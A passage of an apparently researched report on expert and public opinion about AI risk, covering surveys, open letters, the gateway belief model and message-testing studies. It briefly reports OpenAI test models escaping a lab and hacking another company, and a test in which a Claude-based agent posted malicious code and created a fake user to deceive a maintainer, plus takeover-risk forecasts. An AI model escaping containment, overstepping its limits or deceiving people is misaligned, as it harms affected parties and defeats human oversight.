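Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism and used an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk and 4 per cent mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use came first, at 11 per cent. Their survey had a lower response rate than Grace's. Of the 99,516 researchers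 invited, 7.6 per cent started it and 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. I'd be

 cautious about that reading, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could still name misuse, which is already happening. The public is much the same, in that many people take extinction seriously but few put it first.

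### Who counts as an expert

Estimates of extinction risk vary with the kind of expert. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk, 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The specialists have thought longest about the question, but people who expect a catastrophe are also more likely to become specialists. Superforecasters have the best forecasting record, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

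Individual experts differ even more than groups do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both are prominent AI researchers, so a campaign and its opponents can each quote one.

Experts' views also differ by employer and by sex. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much. Pew found a larger difference between men and women: 63 per cent of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 per cent of female experts. With equal numbers of men and women,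 the overall expert figure would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56.

Experts and the public differ little in their economic forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent, and forecasts varied more within each group than between groups.

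### Why experts and the public disagree

Of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the O'Donovan survey, found that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people disagree with scientists only because they lack facts and would agree if given them.

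Missing information explains part of the gap. The public expects slower progress than experts do and is far less likely to expect truck drivers to lose work. A campaign could correct both impressions by explaining plainly what AI can already do.

But science communication researchers widely criticise the deficit model as a general account. It assumes that people disagree about risk because some know less, when they may also be judging who gains, who loses and whether anyone will be accountable if things go wrong. It also gives experts little reason to listen to the public. The researchers surveyed in *Visions, values, voices* wanted the public involved once the technology exists, and not earlier, when people could influence what gets built. The model also can't easily explain why experts disagree with each other. Male and female AI experts presumably know about the same amount about AI, but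 they are 27 percentage points apart on whether it will be good for the country.

Experts and the public may also disagree because they have different values. Two studies support this explanation, finding that the groups made similar forecasts but preferred different policies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI might become able to feel or perceive. Both groups' median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050, but 66 per cent of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems now, against 41 per cent of researchers. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 72 per cent of economists supported retraining workers and only 14 per cent supported a job guarantee, while the public supported both. If values are the main cause, a campaign can ask people what they want done without first persuading them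 to accept an expert's forecast. However, neither study rules out distrust, since people who doubt that developers will behave well also have a reason to want regulation.

Experts and the public also stand to gain and lose different things. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of experts were highly concerned about job losses. Ruth, the invented billing clerk, could agree with the engineer who wrote her practice's billing software about exactly what it does, but the engineer has earned a living from it and Ruth has lost two days' work a week. If this explains the gap, it is a reason to recruit first among people whose work or neighbourhood AI is already changing, and to ask for protections that would help them directly.

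Distrust probably matters as well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. These views didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in daily life, which suggests that people aren't wary only because AI is unfamiliar. But distrust of AI companies can't by itself explain the gap in optimism, because experts distrust them almost as much as the public does and are still optimistic. Where distrust is the obstacle, a campaign would do better with speakers who have no stake in the industry and with demands, such as independent testing, that don't rely on a company's word.

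Campaigners can adopt their own deficit model by assuming that people would act if they understood how dangerous AI is. The Argument's poll is evidence against this, because voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue.

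## Do expert statements change what the public thinks?

Experts' public statements about AI risk have received a lot of press coverage and may have made it easier for officials and AI company staff to speak up, but there is little sign that they have changed public opinion. Similarly, in experiments on climate change, telling people that scientists agree made them much better informed about what scientists think, but only very slightly more worried, and barely increased their support for government action.

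### What the statements asked for

The people who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Decoder. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that they weren't asking for an end to AI research or the withdrawal of existing products. Silicon Valley ignored their request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

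Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the heads of AI companies were willing to sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't commit signatories to stop doing anything. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

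In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published a letter on the right to warn. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over safety, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not punish people who went public after internal channels failed.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, again from the Future of Life Institute, was much more demanding. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in" (Center for AI Safety). More than 50,000 people signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them Steve Bannon, once an aide to President Trump, Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and five Nobel laureates.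 No government has adopted the prohibition. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill has a similar aim, but it isn't clear that the statement influenced it.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a joint letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. The letter's page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now lists 1,171 signatories. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

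In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. A sequel in November outlined possible legislation and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

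Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By that he meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that a person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

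### Attention, respectability and cover

A statement can get journalists and politicians to start discussing an issue. The 2023 and 2025 statements clearly did this with journalists. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of the 2025 statement by the Associated Press, Fox, CBS, the Guardian and others. But the public still ranks AI far down its list of problems.

Polls show no clear effect on opinion either. Concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT reached the public in the same period, and the polls can't separate its effect from that of the early statements. The later statements are easier to judge because opinion was fairly stable, and neither Pew's nor Quinnipiac's repeated questions showed a jump in concern after them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the 2023 extinction sentence as the most successful of these efforts at winning attention,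 but finds little strong evidence that public interest in regulating AI increased.

The extinction statement's organisers mostly wanted to make concern about extinction risk from AI respectable. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of bringing extinction risk into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

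Respectability matters when many people privately agree but each thinks the others don't. An engineer who would welcome a slower pace may keep quiet if colleagues seem happy with the current one. A letter signed by a thousand colleagues corrects that impression, and lets each of them know that the others have seen it too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, gave establishing this "common knowledge" as a reason for signing the 2026 letter. The number of insiders who signed rose from thirteen in 2024, some of them anonymous, to more than a thousand in 2026, including chief scientists. Earlier statements may have helped, but signing had also become much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter, whereas the 2024 signatories were criticising their employers.

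Statements can also give officials political cover. A minister accused of scaremongering for proposing to put inspectors inside AI companies can reply that the head of an AI company has proposed it too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. This is consistent with his proposal having given officials cover, although they may also have been responding to the hacking incident. The Future of Life Institute (2025) offered politicians a second kind of cover by releasing its statement with a survey in which nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

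Expert statements can also give political cover to officials who disagree with campaigners. Amodei's sequel describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", so an official who opposes a pause can now quote a prominent advocate of caution. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei and wants a pause as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement.

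### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model is a theory of how news of expert agreement could change public opinion. It has four steps:

1. A person who underestimates how far scientists agree sees a message giving the true figure.
2. The person's estimate of scientific agreement rises.
3. The higher estimate makes the person believe in the problem more firmly and worry about it more.
4. Belief and worry increase the person's support for public action.

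Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the later changes depend on it. Psychologists developed the model for climate change, where more than 97 per cent of peer-reviewed research supports the conclusion that climate change is happening, but much of the public guesses a lower figure.

*The gateway belief model*, a large replication, tested a message about scientific agreement on climate change with 6,301 Americans chosen to resemble the national population. The message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree, which changed their belief in climate change and their worry about it. These changes were in turn associated with more support for action. The message also increased support directly. Conservatives and people who doubted climate change moved more towards the scientific consensus than others did. The evidence is weakest for the step from belief and worry to support,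 because the experimenters could randomly assign the message but not how worried people became. People who become more worried may differ in other ways that make them readier to support a policy.

The broadest test had less encouraging results. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, mostly recruited through social media. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and a control group did not see this statement. The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's d, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of answers.

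| Outcome | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average reader of the message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 68 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. The figure was about 52 per cent for worry and about 51 per cent for support for public action. Earlier meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, found a similar pattern, with an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement and about 0.1 on people's own beliefs and worry.

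These results don't refute the model. The researchers didn't measure people's beliefs before the message, so they couldn't test whether each step in the model led to the next. Their participants were also younger and better educated than the public, and already estimated scientific agreement at 85 per cent on average, which left little room for that estimate to rise. A brief message costs almost nothing to repeat to millions of people, so even a small effect could be worthwhile. But campaigners who need a large change in policy support shouldn't expect a consensus message to produce it.

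### Would it work for AI?

AI campaigners don't have a figure like 97 per cent, since experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. One candidate is the 78 per cent of 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But that is a fairly mild claim, and the same experts were split between seeing AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent.

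The climate experiment gives reason to doubt that a figure like this would have much effect. A third group also read that 88 per cent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, which made them no more worried or supportive of action. One possible reason is that people had already guessed 84 per cent, so they learned little. Another is that even a small amount of visible dissent can weaken the message. In an experiment described in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025), brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, which tended to reduce their belief and their support for action. Dissent among AI experts is large, so opponents of AI regulation can exploit it without using misinformation.

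Accurate news about expert opinion might also reassure people, because AI experts are far more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for the country. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could reasonably become less worried after learning that the median researcher put the chance at 5 per cent.

Expert statements might have more effect on opinion about AI than they did on climate change. The climate messages had more effect on people who hadn't heard them before, and most people have probably heard less about expert opinion on AI. AI is also less partisan. But the last step of the model predicts support for policy, and most Americans already support regulating AI. They don't see AI as more urgent than the cost of living, and the gateway experiments didn't measure how urgent people found an issue compared with others.

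Nobody seems to have adequately tested whether expert cues, or signals of what experts think, change public opinion on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 per cent of US voters agreed with the extinction sentence. In a 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. Neither poll compared people who knew who had signed it with people who didn't, so neither can show whether the signatories influenced the answers.

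The closest thing to an experiment is the Harvard event, where Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk in March 2026 and then answered challenges from a moderator and the audience. Eighty-nine people completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

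So an hour with an expert can apparently change newcomers' views, at least in the short term. But the event had no control group or later follow-up, the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they heard an hour of argument as well as an expert's opinion. A proper test would randomly assign people to read the same warning unsigned, signed by university researchers, or signed by AI company executives. It would measure perceived agreement, worry, policy support and salience right afterwards and again some weeks later.

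### Are the warnings marketing?

Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, and critics suspect them of advertising, since calling a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity also implies that it is powerful. Critics also allege regulatory capture, in which established firms push for rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. In January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, while Quartz said it also read as "a positioning statement". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the November sequel appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

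Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge and sees Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Amodei has acknowledged being accused of hype and regulatory capture, and points out that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. But sincerity is hard to prove, and a sincere warning can still help a company's business.

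Many people with nothing to sell give the same warning as the AI companies. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, told an audience there that he had spent his career assuming that machines smarter than people would be a good thing. He also said that nobody knows how to keep them under control. Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies too. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site. The agent then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. This would be poor advertising for Claude, although a cynic could say that it makes the model look clever.

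Another test is whether the warning requires any sacrifice from the speaker. A six-week delay is a sacrifice in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Asking the government to coordinate a slowdown is a smaller one, because rivals would have to slow down too. Amodei's September essay describes coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". No company wants to slow down alone, a problem the July signatories also described, and coordination is a sensible way around it. But a company in the lead might also want coordination for purely selfish reasons.

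The public mostly distrusts AI companies, so campaigners can't be sure how people will take executives' warnings about AI. The warnings might be especially convincing because executives don't usually call their own products dangerous, or they might equally confirm a suspicion that the whole industry is insincere. Without an experiment that varies the speaker, it's safer to quote executives mainly to show that even the industry admits AI is dangerous.

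### Nothing for citizens to do

Most of these statements weren't addressed to the public. The pause letter was a request to AI labs, the right-to-warn letter to employers, and the July 2026 letter to the US government. The extinction sentence wasn't a request to anyone in particular. When Christiano tells an audience that there may be a takeover within three years and that labs should stop their algorithm work, hardly anyone in the room can stop that work.

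This could make people feel more helpless rather than more ready to act. The Minnesota truck driver who felt powerless over AI was already afraid, and another thousand signatures wouldn't have given him anything to do. Statements with a specific demand are easier to act on. Once somebody turns Amodei's legislative principles into a bill, a constituent can ask a representative to vote for it, but it's hard to know what voting for a "global priority" would involve.

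The 2025 superintelligence statement did better because anyone could sign it, and it made public consent one of the two conditions for lifting the ban. But signing takes only a minute and is unlikely to lead to further involvement unless the organisers put signatories in touch with a local group.

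## Which messages persuade people, and which lead them to act?

Warnings about extinction make people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they rank last, behind warnings about jobs, children and the environment, when researchers compare which would get people to act. Most of these results are based on what people say they would do. In the largest study to count real signatures, which covered causes other than AI, the arguments that changed the most minds weren't the ones that got the most people to sign.

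### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to see different messages, then asks everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference.

Suppose 1,000 people read a message about AI and jobs, and another 1,000 read nothing. Afterwards, 54 per cent of the readers and 50 per cent of the others want stricter rules on AI. With support near 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000, or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4.4 points. The real effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 8.4, so the message may have had no effect. Cutting the margin to 2 points would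 take about 4,800 people in each group, which few campaigns can afford.

Some problems remain even with a bigger sample. People often guess what the researcher hopes to hear and say it. An effect measured a minute after reading may disappear within days. People also promise more than they do. Ruth, the invented billing clerk, could read about voice-cloning fraud and sincerely say she was very likely to phone her representative, and researchers would count her answer as a success even if she never called.

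### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive, a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Hanna and Bender made a similar complaint in Scientific American that year, and added that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or from academics with industry money. Their worry, now known as the distraction hypothesis, is that people who hear about a speculative catastrophe will pay less attention to biased algorithms, faked images and lost jobs, which would suit the companies responsible for these harms.

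Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

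People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI's capability of causing a catastrophe modestly higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They also rated immediate harms higher, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the smaller difference could be chance. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should have rated those harms lower.

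One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed that threshold. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

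This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop people caring about fraud or bias, at least in one sitting. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion of the two shouldn't be "either-or". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false, which goes beyond what the experiments show. People can worry about both, but newspapers have limited front-page space and a minister may get only one AI bill into a parliamentary session. Critics were partly complaining about how editors and ministers divide that space and time, which no survey of readers can show.

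### What a frightening text changes

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views on loss of control, jobs, safety testing or who is to blame for harms. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. Where one version said nobody fully understands how the models "think", the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The whole study had 815 participants after the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test. The result gives little support to critics who blame the wording of AI coverage more than its subject, and who argue that readers told a chatbot "thinks" or "decides" will imagine a mind and fear or trust it accordingly. Small effects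 could still build up over years of reading, but a campaign probably has better things to do than avoid such words.

A fifth group of 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained unedited excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. For the effect on society, the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising because that topic was by far the closest to the reading.

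The Doomsday finding is weaker than the comparison of wording, because it compares people's answers with their own earlier answers instead of with a control group's. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which may explain part of the change in those answers. They asked the same question about society both times, which makes that result more convincing. America's National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry helped fund the work, and no campaign was involved.

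*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the average rose only slightly, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer as before. The median rose so much because people chose from a few wide bands, and it moved from one band to the next. The audience was self-selected, the survey had no control group, and Soares is a co-author of the study.

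Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, but it had little room to grow. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Some respondents may have felt awkward about disagreeing just after hearing the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. The survey had no question about whether people intended to do anything about the risk.

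### What people say would make them act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* does address action, and campaigners often cite it as proof that extinction messages fail. It combines a message test with a psychological argument that the test only partly supports. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating every message highly because they have to choose between them.

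Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were the weaker themes, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which shows how much a theme's score can depend on the choice of three sentences.

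The ranking only compares the six themes with each other, so a theme could come first without making people more likely to act, or last despite making them far more likely to. The test had no control group, and nobody signed anything. The team's own focus groups also complicate the top result, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

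According to the paper, extinction messages fail for three reasons: people push away thoughts of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three ideas come from earlier psychology, and the message test didn't measure whether any of them explains the ranking. Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* frightened and mobilised many people. The paper's answer is that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That may be right, but it implies that people can face the idea of mass death once they have seen something like it.

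Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a larger test in March 2026. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

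The gap between environmental harm and extinction is large, but it is on an index that doesn't measure how many people were willing to take any action. The post also gives only one signature figure for the whole sample, which doesn't show which messages led people to sign. Social Change Lab had planned eight groups in its funding application on Manifund. If it used eight, each had about 430 people, and a difference in signing rates between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. The application lists the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund among Social Change Lab's recent funders. A climate funder might welcome the finding that environmental harm came first, but Social Change Lab registered its plan in advance, which limits its freedom to choose a convenient result.

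Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. That doesn't prove that anger causes action, because people already inclined to act may get angry more easily. Research on climate change seems to favor positive messages instead. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a test of 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans.

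### Messages from campaign consultants

Campaign consultants test messages for a purpose, and their results should be read with that in mind. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script about AI. The first version argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

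Between the two rounds, the full extent of OpenAI's hacking incident emerged, in which the AI company Hugging Face was the victim. Engagious replaced the three executives with that story. It horrified many participants, most of whom hadn't heard it before, and they began to treat catastrophe as plausible. The firm now recommends discussing current problems, the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophe, and specific rules such as incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", in that order.

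This is a useful hint about executives as messengers, but it isn't an experiment. The second round used different sessions, and the new script also admitted that the story sounded like Hollywood and replaced a line about AI making people dumber with one about dehumanisation. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious also reports that a rival, optimistic script did badly, but this would be stronger evidence if the industry had written that script. The firm doesn't name a client. Participants in the first round backed all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners who only want agreement with those policies may not need to mention extinction.

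The largest test of messages about corporate power has been in party politics. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than 1,000 short videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. The example it prints predicts that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, accuses "mega-corporations" of planning to keep the profits, and promises a guaranteed job, healthcare and housing at the expense of billionaires. Such a video can't show that anger at AI companies persuades people, because the promise of healthcare might win votes by itself.

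*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the whole exercise a campaign tool. It objects that the poll made people choose between helping workers and enriching tech companies, and that no mainstream economic research supports the 75 per cent figure. The second objection is more serious for anyone using message tests, because an alarming number can raise a video's score whether or not it is true. A campaign that chooses its facts by their scores will drift towards making false claims.

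The table shows agreement alongside willingness to act. Only the extinction figure under "Agreement" measures the effect of a message. The others are poll results, which show how many people would already agree with a message before hearing it.

| Subject | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hoes and Gilardi: belief that AI could cause it rose by about a quarter of a point out of five | *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: last of six themes. Social Change Lab: 14 out of 100 |
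| Jobs | Blue Rose Research: 79% worry that government has no plan for job losses from AI | *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: first of six. Social Change Lab: 58 out of 100 |
| Children | *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: 69% of parents worry about a child's romance with an AI | *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: second of six |
| Surveillance | YouGov: 83% worry about technology's effect on personal privacy | Not among the six themes |
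| Corporate power | Blue Rose Research: 55% would make tech companies pay for jobs AI eliminates | *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: inequality, the nearest theme, in the bottom half |

Messages about jobs and children do well at both persuading people and getting them to act. Surveillance is the biggest unknown, because many people worry about privacy but hardly anyone has tested whether they would act on that worry.

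### Changing minds and getting signatures

Campaigns usually assume that a message that convinces people will also lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part twice. Participants talked to an AI chatbot for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or animal welfare. In the control group, it discussed something non-political. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to hear from the organisation.

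The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most weren't the versions that produced most signatures. In the first experiment, a chatbot told to supply plenty of facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the other chatbots, yet signing rose by about the same amount with both. In the second, the factual approach was the best of eight at changing minds and the worst at getting signatures:

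| Approach | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| All techniques combined | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. So facts may be the best way to persuade the unconvinced, while supporters may mainly need to be asked to act. Since most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, a campaign could gain more by asking people who agree with it to act than by persuading the rest.

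The evidence that attitudes and action are completely unrelated is weaker than the sample size suggests. The first experiment found a correlation of 0.05 between them, but the researchers calculated it from only 15 versions of the conversation, so the data would still be consistent with a true correlation of about 0.5. None of the petitions was about AI risk, the researchers paid people to take part, and signing is easy. Still, even the least effective approach raised signing by 16 points, so the choice of argument apparently mattered less than getting someone to complete a conversation. Organisers who rely on personal contact start from the same assumption.

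### Measuring the mobilisation gap

The size of the mobilisation gap depends heavily on what counts as action. Suppose 70 per cent of adults are concerned about AI, 25 per cent would sign a petition and 1 per cent would join a group. The gap is then 45 percentage points if action means signing a petition, and 69 if it means joining a group.

The gap between concern and action can also shrink because fewer people are concerned. If concern fell from 70 to 40 per cent and the share of people taking action fell from 7 to 4 per cent, the gap would narrow from 63 to 36 points, even though the campaign had lost nearly half its active supporters. The share of concerned people who act is a more informative measure, and in this example it stays at 10 per cent.

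Either measure needs a record of what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues could see who said they would sign and who finished the form. A campaign can do the same with its own sign-up page, then count who comes to a meeting a month later. Social Change Lab's figure of more than a quarter is encouraging, but those people had just read about AI harms and had a petition in front of them, so it is closer to an upper limit for one easy action than to an estimate of how many Britons would sign unprompted.

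### Should a campaign lead with extinction?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for starting with concrete harms. It accepts that the extinction risk is real, but argues that politicians respond to organised voters, and that voters organise over data centres, children and livelihoods. It compares PauseAI's London march of February 2026, then its biggest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The two aren't equivalent, since signing a petition takes far less time than marching, and the town's residents had a local decision to influence.

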